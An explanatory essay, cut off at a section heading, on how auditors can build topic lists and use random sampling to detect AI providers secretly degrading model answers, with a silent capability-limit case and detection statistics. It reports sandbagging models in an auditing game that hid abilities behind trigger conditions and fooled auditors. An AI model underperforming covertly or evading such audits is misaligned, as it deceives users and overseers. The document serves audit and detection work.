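# How auditors define the list of subjects from which AI audit topics are drawn

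## Why an audit for hidden underperformance needs a list of subjects

An AI provider, the company that serves a model to users and can change how it answers, can make the answers worse on some subjects without telling anyone. An outside auditor looking for this covert underperformance has to question the model and judge its answers, and has time to test only a limited number of subjects. An auditor with no clue about where to look can choose subjects at random. Random selection requires a list of subjects, which statisticians call a sampling frame, and a subject missing from the frame can't be selected however long the testing goes on. Survey statisticians have dealt with the problems of such lists when counting people, farms and businesses, and much of what they know also applies to lists of topics.

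### The Claude Fable 5 safeguard

In June 2026 Anthropic announced covert underperformance that it had introduced itself. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a general-use language model, and Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer restrictions and went only to vetted partners. In its launch post, Anthropic said that classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, would flag requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a competitor). Flagged requests would go to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic would tell the user each time. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In all other sessions, the company wrote, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

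The post left out a fourth area, which appeared only in the system card, the long document in which a developer reports its safety tests and safeguards. The essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) quotes the original passage in full. Anthropic had added limits on help with "frontier LLM development", meaning building the most advanced large language models. Its examples were pipelines for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), infrastructure for spreading training over many machines, and the design of machine learning chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, and would not be replaced by another model.

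Anthropic named three methods as examples. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers that the provider adds to the model's internal activity to push its output in some direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the passage, it did not specify the unit of "traffic" or give a figure for how much worse the answers would become.

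The current card no longer contains this passage. It is still dated 9 June, but the text has been revised, and the changelog entry of 11 June in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records that the old safeguard was replaced by one that visibly falls back to an Opus model. In the section on the risk that the model undermines research at other AI developers, Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models under the earlier version, and deleted the word "further" because this safeguard no longer differed in kind from the rest. The original wording is now available only in copies made before the revision. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* both reproduce long excerpts that match the full quotation word for word where they overlap with it. The revised card also confirms the substance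 of the passage, since its section on model welfare still describes the first version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures.

Protest began within hours of the release, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic reversed course in under 48 hours, according to thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In the Claude apps, a flagged request on frontier LLM development now goes to Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. The API blocks such requests by default and gives developers a reason.

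Anthropic had restricted the subject because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It said it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical limit would also hold back the firms most willing to break those terms.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for keeping the safeguard silent, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). The company said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and released sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic went on to call this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The point about probing has some merit. As *Thoughts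 on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out, automated attacks on safeguards try many prompts and use each refusal as a hint for the next attempt, and an answer that is only slightly worse gives them little to work with. But the essay also raises the question of why, if silence resists attack so well, Anthropic did not use it for cybersecurity, where misuse seems more pressing.

Much of the criticism was about power. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes Interconnects, thought Anthropic was entrenching its market position in the guise of safety, and called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". Goldman reported that Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected to Anthropic letting itself use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Will Brown of the start-up Prime Intellect, quoted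 in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*, thought Anthropic was telling the public that it trusted nobody else to do AI research. Willison welcomed the reversal but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category.

The criticisms that matter most to an auditor were about error. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* says that user complaints about visible refusals made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more precise, but users can't complain about a refusal they cannot see. The essay adds that the boundary of "frontier LLM development" is blurry, that safety researchers could not tell whether their own work fell inside it, and that Anthropic could have widened it later without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders therefore could not have checked the promise of very few false positives. The visible version has a drawback too. Anthropic told Goldman that users might meet more false positives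 while it refined the classifiers.

Anthropic disclosed the Fable 5 safeguard before any audit found it, and a reader of the card, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to the passage. The case shows that a provider can put covert underperformance into a commercial product. It doesn't show whether outside testing would have caught it, because the disclosure came on the day of the release and testers had no chance to find it unaided. The closest evidence comes from a commenter under the *Thoughts* essay, who was checking the mathematics of a machine-learning preprint when the new, visible safeguard switched the work to Opus 4.8. The commenter wrote that the quality of the work was high enough that the switch would have gone unnoticed without the notification. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns a substitute model, but it suggests that users' impressions are a poor way to detect underperformance.

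*Notes on Inference Integrity* makes the general argument. It is an essay by Forethought, a research organisation that had previously worked on model specs, the documents in which developers state how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's model spec, Claude's Constitution, the model should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. The Fable 5 safeguard steered the model against this aim without changing the training target, because Anthropic applied it at inference time, while the model was answering. Forethought infers that published training targets alone cannot assure users of how the deployed system will behave. A provider could use the same method to make an honest model less honest on sensitive questions, or to bias an impartial one towards a company or a government. It could introduce and withdraw such changes quickly, and target them at a demographic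 group, a political party or a single person. Governments could pressure it to make such changes. Forethought wants companies to pledge not to use interventions of this sort without disclosing them, and to publish "system specs" that cover the whole deployed system, with third-party verification later.

Such interventions are clearly feasible, since Anthropic built and shipped one. Forethought's other claim, that outsiders would find them very hard to detect, is plausible but rests on reasoning about how fast and how narrow they can be. Forethought cites no trial in which outsiders looked for one and failed. The claim is strongest for interventions aimed at particular people. A list of topics doesn't help auditors find these, because an audit by topic can only detect underperformance that depends on the topic, and the auditor's account might get good answers on everything.

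### Why the subjects come from a random draw

If Anthropic had left the passage out of the card, an auditor guided by the launch post would have tested cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and found that the fallback worked as announced. Some auditors might also have thought of AI research. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, said in a post quoted by Goldman that he had been predicting a move in this direction for eight months. But a list based on suspicion includes only the subjects people already suspect, and a provider with something to hide can guess most of them.

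A lottery takes the choice away from both sides. The provider cannot know beforehand which topics to keep clean. And because each topic on the list has a known chance of selection, good answers on the topics drawn are evidence about the ones nobody tested, which is not true of topics that an auditor picked by hunch. (With a real lead the auditor should forget the lottery. Once Ready had pointed to the passage, asking directly about pretraining pipelines would have been far cheaper.)

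Finding something rare by random drawing takes many draws. If topics are drawn in proportion to traffic, a restriction that affects 0.03% of traffic takes about 10,000 draws for a 95% chance of being drawn at least once. Drawing it may not be enough, because the test can still miss the degradation. The probability that testing a degraded topic reveals the degradation is the audit's detection power, and it depends on having good answers to compare with. Two commenters under the *Thoughts* essay disagreed about how easy such degradation is to detect. One thought a determined state would work out the pattern of weakened answers in a few hours. The other doubted that anyone who had never seen the model's full-strength work on AI research could easily tell the two apart. Neither offered a test, but the second seems more likely to be right about auditors, since they too see only what the provider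 serves.

A random draw needs a frame, which determines the units that can be selected. *Survey Coverage* (1990), a report by a group of US government statisticians called the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology, follows the statistician Leslie Kish in counting as frames both physical lists and procedures that account for every unit without listing it. The report mentions a survey that sampled customers as they left a store. The researchers used a watch to draw intervals of time and did not need a list of customers. An auditor with access to a provider's live traffic could similarly take whatever request arrives at a random moment, but outside auditors rarely have that access.

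Statisticians for the US Consumer Price Index use another procedure, which doesn't require a complete list of what is for sale. They sample shops, then draw narrower and narrower classes of goods within each shop until they reach one particular item to price. A topic audit can work the same way, from a field such as computing to a branch, then to a topic, then to a question. Each step still needs a short list to draw from, and if a branch is missing from the list at the second step, none of its topics can be drawn.

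### The terms in a small example

The target population is everything the audit wants to draw a conclusion about. Survey statisticians have found that defining it is difficult. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology discusses a study of "children of recent immigrants", a phrase too vague to draw a sample from. Its suggested replacement specifies people aged roughly 5 to 17, enrolled in grades 1 to 12 of US public schools, in households where a related head has lived in the country for five years or less. Auditors need to define "frontier LLM development" just as specifically before they can audit it.

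A hypothetical provider's users ask about six matters. Of every 10,000 requests, 5,000 are about spreadsheet formulas, 3,000 about web page layout, 1,500 about database queries, 400 about image classifiers, 60 about pretraining pipelines and 40 about chip design for machine learning. Each of these is a subject, which here means the narrowest category of request for which the provider could selectively make answers worse. How narrow a subject can be depends on the provider's technology, not on the auditor's choice of words. If a classifier can distinguish requests about pretraining pipelines from requests about image classifiers, they are two subjects, even if library catalogues group them together.

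Without the provider's figures, the auditor builds a frame of six entries from public sources. Each entry is one line of the frame and may cover one subject, several or none.

| Entry in the frame | Subjects it reaches | Requests per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet formulas | Spreadsheet formulas | 5,000 |
| Web page layout | Web page layout | 1,500 (half of 3,000) |
| Web design | Web page layout | 1,500 (the other half) |
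| Database queries | Database queries | 1,500 |
| Machine learning | Image classifiers; pretraining pipelines | 460 |
| Punched-card layout | None | 0 |
| (no entry) | Chip design for machine learning | 40 |

If the provider secretly weakens its answers on pretraining pipelines and chip design, the auditor's chance of asking about them depends on the weighting, the rule that sets each entry's chance of selection. With equal chances, "Machine learning" comes up in one draw out of six. If the auditor then picks questions within that entry in proportion to what users ask, 60 out of every 460 are about pretraining pipelines, which makes about 2.2% of all draws. If entries are weighted by traffic instead, the figure falls to 0.6%. Chip design has no chance of selection under any weighting.

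The example also shows why the auditor must decide early whether the target population consists of subjects or of requests. Undercoverage is the share of the target population that no entry in the frame covers. Here it is 17% of subjects (one in six) but only 0.4% of requests. Both figures are correct, but an auditor who reported only the second would make the frame sound nearly complete, even though it missed one of the two subjects that the provider had tampered with.

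### Four ways a frame goes wrong

Kish (1965) called a frame perfect if each element of the population appears on it separately and exactly once, and nothing else appears on it. He derived four defects from this definition, and the invented frame has one of each.

Chip design is a missing element. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology treats this as the most worrying defect in a frame, because no sample from a frame can reveal what the frame lacks. This applies equally to topic audits. Researchers tend to assume that the missing units resemble the listed ones, an assumption the committee calls often tenuous. The gaps can be large even in careful work. The committee estimated 23% undercoverage of Hispanic males aged 14 and over in the Current Population Survey, a major US household survey. New arrivals are a common cause. In Florida and New York, new business accounts took a median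 of 120 days to get onto the unemployment-insurance file that served as a frame for business surveys. Similarly, people start asking about a new programming library or a newly announced drug at once, before it is added to the topic list. Auditors have a further problem, because a provider that knows the frame can choose to underperform on a subject that is not on it, whereas businesses are seldom left off a government file to hide them from statisticians.

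The entry "Machine learning" covers two subjects, and Kish called such a listing a cluster. The committee's examples are a list of single-family houses that includes some duplexes, and a list of farm operators in which one name stands for several farms. Interviewers who lack a rule for such cases may visit whichever farm is nearest. An auditor who draws "Machine learning" and asks only one question, about recognising cats in photographs, makes the same mistake and will record a good answer even though performance is degraded on the entry's other subject. No draw of entries will reveal this, because the entry was drawn and tested. The remedy is either to change the frame's granularity, meaning how finely it divides the target population into entries, or to set a rule for spreading questions within each entry. Even a fine division by subject can fail when the trigger is something other than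 the subject of the question. For example, the security firm CrowdStrike found that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt contained politically sensitive words.

Punched-card layout is a foreign element, because nobody in the target population asks about it. If every entry in this frame has an equal chance of selection, an average of one draw in six is wasted on it. The model will presumably answer the questions well, so an auditor who does not recognise such entries will count passed tests on subjects that the target population never asks about. Closed businesses cause a similar problem in surveys. If a closed firm stays on the list, is sampled and does not reply, and the statisticians fill in a figure as though it were still trading, the estimate is biased. For a topic list, the equivalent precaution is to check that users do ask about an entry before counting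 its result.

The remaining subject, web page layout, appears twice under different names. If every entry has an equal chance, it gets a third of all draws, whereas a clean list of the six subjects would give it a sixth. If the provider had weakened its answers on that subject, the auditor would find the problem sooner than the weighting intended and would then overstate how much of the population it affects. Duplicates are the easiest defect to correct once found, because the auditor can merge the entries or halve their chances, but finding them takes work. The Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology describes farm lists that include both the name of the farm and the name of the farmer, where the only way to find the duplicates is to collect the extra names and check them against the frame. Anyone who compiles medical topics from several sources faces the same problem with "heart attack"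 and "myocardial infarction."

In 1980 the statistician Judith Lessler added two errors to Kish's four: wrong auxiliary information and too little information to locate the element. Auxiliary information is whatever the frame records about an entry besides its name. In a topic list, that would typically be an estimate of traffic, which is used in the weighting, or a label such as "computing", which determines whether the entry is in scope. The committee reports that the US Census Bureau's central register of businesses held a relatively large number of firms with no industry code. These firms were missing from every industry frame derived from the register, although most of them turned out to belong in one. A topic with a missing or wrong label drops out of an audit in the same way, even though it is on the list. An entry such as "systems" is an example of the second error, because it is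 so vague that no two auditors would derive the same question from it.

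## What random draws from a topic list guarantee

If the frame has none of these defects, the auditor can calculate the chance of catching a provider that has weakened some of its answers. The auditor can also work backwards through the same calculation to determine what they may claim after finding no weakened answers.

### The detection formula

Let q be the share of the frame's weight on degraded entries. If all entries are equally likely to be drawn and the provider has degraded 10 out of 1,000, q is 1%. Let d be the detection power and n the number of draws.

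One draw exposes the provider only if the auditor happens to draw a degraded entry, which has probability q, and the test then reveals the degradation, which has probability d. So a draw succeeds with probability qd and fails with probability 1 − qd. If the draws are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − qd)^n, and the probability of catching the provider at least once is

1 − (1 − qd)^n

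Veterinary epidemiologists use this formula to support the claim that a country's cattle are free of an infection. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) gives it with the diagnostic test's sensitivity in place of d and a "design prevalence" in place of q. The design prevalence is a level of infection that epidemiologists choose in advance, because nobody knows the true level and only a perfect test of every animal could prove that it is zero. An AI auditor likewise has to choose a degraded share that would matter, then work out how likely the audit is to catch a provider at that level.

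Solving for n gives the number of draws needed for a chosen probability of detection P:

n = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − qd)

*Scientific Opinion on the assessment of the control measures*, a European document on foot and mouth disease, uses this version to set how many samples vets should collect. Auditors need few draws to find a common problem. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for auditing research that AI systems help to carry out, calculates that if a quarter of all items would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. It adds that auditors have to rely more on signs of risk when the failure rate is lower.

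Anthropic's figure for the original Fable 5 safeguard is 0.03% of traffic. If that means 0.03% of requests, and the auditor can draw at random from everything users send, then q is 0.0003. An auditor who recognizes every affected request drawn would need 9,985 draws for a 95% chance of finding at least one, since ln(0.05) / ln(0.9997) is about 9,984.3. Finding the first affected request takes 3,333 draws on average, but an auditor who stops after 3,333 draws has only a 63% chance of having found one.

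If the test reveals the degradation only three times in ten, d is 0.3, qd falls to 0.00009, and the auditor needs about 33,300 requests. For small shares, the number of requests needed depends on q and d only through their product. Making the degradation three times harder to recognise therefore protects a provider as much as restricting a third as many requests.

These figures depend on the draws being independent. They are not if the auditor first draws a branch of computing and then takes ten topics from it, since a provider that has weakened one topic in a branch has probably weakened its neighbours. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* handles the same problem with cows from one herd. Its correction, the design effect, is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of units taken from each group and ρ measures how alike the members of a group are, from 0 for no more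 alike than strangers to 1 for identical. Suppose an auditor takes ten topics from each of 30 branches and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 2.8, and the 300 draws are worth about 107 independent ones. (The 0.2 is invented, and an auditor would have to estimate ρ from pilot results.)

### When a single entry is degraded

Independent draws can select the same entry twice. On a list of modest length it is better to cross off each entry after testing it, which statisticians call drawing without replacement. The calculation for one degraded entry among 1,000 is then very simple. Fifty draws cover 5% of the list, so with perfect detection they find the entry 5% of the time. A 95% chance takes 950 draws. (Without crossing off, it would take 2,995.)

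Finding a degraded entry takes far fewer draws when more entries are degraded. If k of N entries are degraded, the probability that n draws without replacement include at least one is 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With five degraded entries in 1,000, a 95% chance takes 450 draws, and with fifty it takes 57. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about audits of private records. If each record has a 10% chance of selection, the audit includes at least one of fifty bad records more than 99% of the time, but a single bad record only 10% of the time.

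A provider can exploit random draws by weakening its model on only one subject, which an auditor who can test 5% of the list will probably miss. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes that clients check random pieces of the computation behind a provider's fine-tuning and inference, and finds that the protection depends on the smallest number of pieces an attack must touch. Skipping training steps is the easiest attack to catch because it affects many pieces, while tampering with the model's parameters in only one step is harder to catch. In a topic audit, the equivalent of that one step is a single subject.

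If one entry is degraded and a test of it reveals the problem with probability d, the auditor's chance of success is d × n/N, which cannot exceed d however many entries are drawn. If d is 0.3, an auditor who tests all 1,000 entries once still misses the degraded one 70% of the time. Asking nine questions about every entry would raise the chance of success to about 96%, but only if each question has an independent 30% chance of revealing the problem. If the provider's method fools the auditor on one question for a reason that applies equally to the others, asking the other eight does not improve the chance.

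For finding degradation, a fixed budget is usually better spent on a few questions about many entries than on many questions about a few, even though repeated questions make each result feel more solid. With d at 0.3, two questions on one entry reveal a problem there 51% of the time, whereas one question on each of two separately drawn entries gives a 30% chance at each of two places where the problem might be. Repeated questions are worthwhile when the auditor has nearly exhausted the list or has a suspicious answer to follow up.

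### What a clean result proves

Most audits of a long list will find nothing, either because nothing is wrong or because the draws missed it. The auditor can still say which degraded shares would have been hard to miss. Setting the probability of a clean audit to 5% and solving for q gives

q = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

With perfect detection and 300 draws, q is 0.99%. If the provider had degraded more than about 1% of the frame's weight, fewer than one audit in twenty would have come back clean. This is a 95% confidence bound, which the rule of three approximates as 3/n. When detection is imperfect, the bound is divided by d, so with d at 0.3, 300 clean draws bound the degraded share at 3.3%.

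Auditors of AI already use such bounds. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) sets out a protocol in which auditors run an AI research agent repeatedly and count how often a particular event occurs. To show with 99% confidence that the event occurs in fewer than 5% of runs, they need 90 runs without it, and they registered 96. The paper also calculates that if the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 38% chance of seeing no events in 96 runs, so that result would be very weak evidence against a problem that rare.

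The probability that the provider is honest, or even that the degraded share is below 1%, depends partly on what one believed before the audit. A 95% bound therefore does not mean that either probability is 95%. Meletis and colleagues treat the equivalent of the probability of honesty, the probability of freedom from infection, as a separate quantity and calculate it with Bayes' theorem. If someone thinks the provider has either degraded 1% of the frame or left it alone, and gives each an even chance, 300 clean draws with perfect detection lower the chance of degradation to about 5%. For someone who began 90% sure of degradation, the same draws lower it only to 31%. An auditor who reports a probability of honesty should therefore also report the starting assumption.

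The formula has no term for false alarms. If the auditor's test wrongly flags one sound entry in ten, 300 draws from an honest provider will produce about 30 flags. Vets commonly assume a false-alarm rate of zero because they investigate every positive result until they confirm or refute it. An AI auditor can do the same by asking new questions about each flagged entry. But if the auditor sometimes dismisses a real finding at this second stage, detection power falls, so d in the formula has to be the chance that a degraded entry is flagged at the first stage and confirmed at the second.

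### Weighting decides what the result is about

Because q is a share of the frame's weight, it depends on how the auditor sets each entry's chance of selection. Suppose a provider degrades ten of 1,000 entries, all on the dosing of drugs for rare diseases. They make up 1% of the entries and account for 0.03% of requests. A panel of doctors scores each entry for the harm that a bad answer could do, and the ten receive 5% of the total score. The table gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of detection if each draw is independent and the test is perfect.

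| Chances of selection | What a clean audit bounds | Degraded share in the example | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Share of entries | 1% | 299 |
| In proportion to traffic | Share of requests | 0.03% | 9,985 |
| In proportion to harm scores | Share of stakes | 5% | 59 |

Giving every topic an equal chance of being drawn suits a regulator enforcing a rule that providers must not covertly weaken answers on any subject, and a researcher measuring how widely a provider interferes. It also gives small fields the same protection as large ones. The drawback is that the result depends on how the list is divided. If someone splits "spreadsheet formulas", a topic the provider isn't degrading, into forty entries, the share of entries that are degraded falls even though the provider has changed nothing.

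A company that buys access to a model will mostly want traffic weights, because it wants to know how many of its requests are likely to get a worse answer. A consumer-protection agency will also mostly want them if it wants to say how much of the service customers paid for and did not get. Providers are also most likely to report their own restrictions in terms of traffic, as Anthropic did.

Harm weights are for organisations that will answer for the consequences, such as a hospital, an insurer or an election authority. But the stakes are a matter of judgement. A clean audit therefore bounds a share of the harm scores that one panel assigned, and a panel of economists would have scored the list differently. Meletis and colleagues describe a related measure in animal health, the expected cost of error, which is the probability of missing an infection multiplied by the economic damage of missing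 it. In principle, a government can also use this measure to decide when to stop testing, since more testing costs money but lowers the expected damage. They concede that the damage from an undetected outbreak is hard to predict, and the damage from slightly worse answers about drug doses would surely be harder still to predict.

A bound under one weighting can be almost worthless under another. If the 900 least popular entries in a frame of 1,000 attract only 0.9% of requests between them, a provider could degrade all 900, and an audit of 300 draws weighted by traffic would still find no degraded entries about 7% of the time. The auditor could then conclude that no more than 1% of requests are affected, but the result does not rule out that 90% of the entries are. Conversely, if 300 draws with equal chances find no degraded entries, they limit the number of degraded entries to about ten,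 but those might be the ten busiest on the list.

Auditors could also weight by suspicion. Vets call this risk-based sampling and concentrate their tests on the herds where infection is most likely. In the formula, this raises q and speeds up detection if the suspicion is right, but lowers q if it is wrong. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* recommends a mixture, with auditors free to choose some items by importance or warning signs while drawing a portion at random or from each organisational unit in turn. An auditor who uses 150 of 300 draws on suspicions has 150 left for the equal lottery. If none of those finds a degraded entry, the auditor can bound the degraded share of entries at about 2%, instead of the 1% that all 300 would give. That loss of precision seems worthwhile only when there is a decent lead.

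### The bound when the list has gaps

All of this concerns the frame, and the first defect on Kish's list was a subject that the frame leaves out. Financial auditors rule out this defect by definition. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* cites a definition of "population" as the data from which the auditor selects a sample and about which the auditor wants to draw conclusions. A complete ledger fits both parts of that definition, but a topic list differs from the full set of subjects the auditor wants to draw conclusions about by the undercoverage, u.

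The share of the target population that the provider has degraded is

u × (degraded share outside the frame) + (1 − u) × (degraded share inside it)

Random draws limit only the second share. Call its bound b. Nothing in the sample limits the first share, which could be as high as 100%, so the bound for the whole target population is

u + (1 − u) × b

If 300 random draws turn up no degraded topics and detection is perfect, b is about 1%. If the frame also misses 20% of the target population, the bound for the whole population is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.01, or about 21%. The audit is therefore compatible with degradation of about a fifth of everything users ask about, even though it limits degradation within the frame to about 1%.

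More draws barely help.

| Clean draws | Bound for the frame | Bound for the target population if u is 20% | Bound for the target population if u is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.99% | 20.8% | 5.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 20.1% | 5.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Increasing the number of draws from 300 to 30,000 lowers the bound by less than one percentage point. Cutting undercoverage from 20% to 10%, still with 300 draws, lowers it to 10.9%. Once an auditor has a few hundred clean draws, the next month of work should probably go toward adding missing subjects to the list.

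The auditor has to measure u in the same unit as the weighting. The small invented frame in the previous section left out one subject in six but only 0.4% of requests. Setting aside the frame's other defects, 300 clean draws would put an upper bound of 17.5% on the share of subjects that are degraded, and 1.4% on the share of requests. The same frame can therefore be good enough for a corporate customer but inadequate for a regulator who cares about every subject.

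An auditor who wants to claim less than u + (1 − u)b needs separate evidence for the smaller figure. The auditor could fairly argue that the worst case is far-fetched, because a provider that weakened its answers to a fifth of all requests would probably hear about it from users. But that reason comes from outside the sample, as does any assumption that the missing subjects resemble the listed ones.

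The audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, classifies this as "nonsampling risk", meaning risk that remains however large the sample is. The standard's example is that writing to customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books cannot be relied on to reveal debts that nobody recorded. Nonsampling risk also includes an auditor's failure to recognise a misstatement in a document they examine, which in a topic audit corresponds to a detection power below 1.

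### How low detection power can be

Auditors can learn how likely they are to detect a weakened model only by practising on models that someone else has secretly weakened. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, did this with the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes their contest over "sandbagging", in which a model conceals what it can do during an evaluation. People trained the models to underperform, so the contest is a fairly close match for a provider that weakens a model on purpose.

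A red team of three or four people prepared five models and chose the evaluation tasks, such as coding problems, science questions and hacking challenges. Two models underperformed unless the prompt contained a hidden password, and the rules required at least one task on which the password raised the score by at least 10 percentage points. The other three were benign, but the red team had trained two of them to have odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team of similar size had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tasks. It could compare the models with one weak model that it knew to be honest, but not with each other.

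The sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, hid their abilities in different ways. Cedar underperformed on many tasks by imitating a real, smaller model, so its mistakes were the kind a weaker model would naturally make. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, and only when the descriptions of its tools had the usual indentation of four spaces. It did well when they had two.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and measure the models' internal activity, but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak after a change of prompt raised the hacking score by 8 points, but it also put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for each of the three benign models. It said it was confident that only Cedar was fit for deployment.

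In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. It trained them on a single correct solution to a task and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's did, and the team identified it with 96% confidence. The team also cleared one of the benign models. But it ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, and it lowered its suspicion of Oak. It finished with two correct out of five. Analysis after the game showed that the same training would have raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by about 35 points.

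These results should not be used to estimate d, even though the blue team flagged one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, a rate of one half. In the first phase it also flagged every benign model, so those flags carried no useful information. The scoring rules also gave it a reason to exaggerate its confidence. Two sandbagging models are far too few for an estimate, and Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot offer quantitative detection rates or statistical guarantees. In an easier practice game, where the red team made only a token effort, the blue team caught one sandbagging model, had moderate suspicions of the other, and raised no false alarms.

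The game does show that skilled people with days to spend can examine a deliberately weakened model and judge it sound. They also had the models' weights, whereas a topic auditor can usually only send questions to a provider's service and read the answers. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes methods limited to that kind of access as largely ineffective, and notes that the more promising ones need deeper access than companies often grant to external evaluators.

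Two differences suggest that a topic audit would go better. The blue team had no strong honest model for comparison, but an auditor can compare a provider's answers on one subject with its answers on neighbouring subjects or with a rival model's answers. The red team also built its models specifically to defeat the tests, and a provider in a hurry may be clumsier.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results against a cruder form of underperformance. The researchers gave models a hidden instruction to be as cautious as possible on a safety benchmark of harmful requests, either throughout or only in some cases. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as a model failing easy items while passing hard ones. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of genuine models, the method caught at least 80% of the selective cases without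 a clean copy of the suspect model. But the underperformance came from a prompt and concerned caution about harmful requests, which is easier to score than a subtly worse piece of engineering advice. The method also needs a full set of scored questions for each model, while a topic auditor may have only a few per entry.

With d at 0.8, the search for an affected 0.03% of requests takes about 12,500 draws. With d at 0.1, it takes about 100,000, and 300 clean draws give a loose upper bound of 9.9% on the degraded share of the frame. If a provider can imitate a weaker model so well that d is close to zero, no number of draws gives a useful bound. An auditor who reports the bound without the assumed d omits the number most open to dispute.

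## Lists built from subject classifications

An audit soon gains more from adding missing subjects to its list than from drawing more topics. The quickest way to collect many subjects is to borrow an existing classification. Librarians have sorted what people write books about, labour analysts have sorted paid work, and researchers who test AI models have sorted academic knowledge. Each group left out subjects for reasons that made sense for its own work, and an auditor who borrows its list will be missing those subjects too.

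### Turning a classification into a frame

The auditor needs a classification designed for something close to the target population. For a model that companies use for office work, a list of occupational tasks is an obvious candidate. The US Department of Labor sponsors O*NET, a database of what people do in their jobs. Release 31.0 contains 18,838 task statements, grouped by occupation, and its Creative Commons licence lets anyone copy or adapt them.

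The auditor next chooses a level of the tree. O*NET has 98 minor groups of occupations, 459 broad occupations and 1,016 occupational titles, with tasks below them. Only 923 of the titles have data, and the other 93 are military or residual. A higher level gives a shorter list of broader entries. The level also affects the weighting. If every task is equally likely to be selected, an occupation with thirty tasks counts three times as much as one with ten. An auditor can mix levels, for example by using tasks within computing and broad occupations elsewhere, as long as they record each entry's chance of selection.

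Some schemes rank their entries, and auditors could use the rankings to shorten the list. O*NET's *Task Statements* labels a task "core" if its relevance to the occupation is at least 67% and its average importance rating is at least 3.0, and "supplemental" otherwise. A list of core tasks would be shorter and more typical, but it would omit work that only a minority of people in an occupation do. Rare tasks seem the wrong ones to drop, because the original Fable 5 restriction applied to rare work.

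Large classifications also have residual categories for whatever their makers did not list separately. O*NET defines *Engineers, All Other* only as "All engineers not listed separately" and provides no task data for it. The category's 2024 employment figure is 158,800 people, more than twice the figure for computer hardware engineers, although it appears to include some narrower occupations that have their own entries. An auditor who builds the frame from the task file alone will omit everything that belongs only to this category, and the file has no blank line to mark the omission.

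One remedy is to borrow data from similar occupations. According to an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the economists Matthew Dey and Mark Loewenstein filled in missing occupational characteristics from the occupations with the most similar wages. This is reasonable for estimating values such as an average skill level, but it adds little to a topic list, because the borrowed tasks are already on the list and questions about them would not cover whatever made the job hard to classify.

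Splitting the category takes more work but is more useful. O*NET's *Industries* groups "Engineers, All Other" with eight specific occupations, including robotics, photonics and microsystems engineers. An auditor can split the category further by asking engineers what else belongs there and giving each answer its own entry. The auditor should report anything that still has no entry as undercoverage.

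The auditor then writes questions for each entry. A language model cannot do an occupational task such as directing technicians, so the auditor has to turn the task into a request that a user might plausibly make, or remove it from the list. Benchmarks come with questions already written, but reusing them is risky because a provider can recognise published questions and have the model answer them to the best of its ability. Keeping the benchmark's subject list and writing new questions is safer.

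### What the purpose of a scheme leaves out

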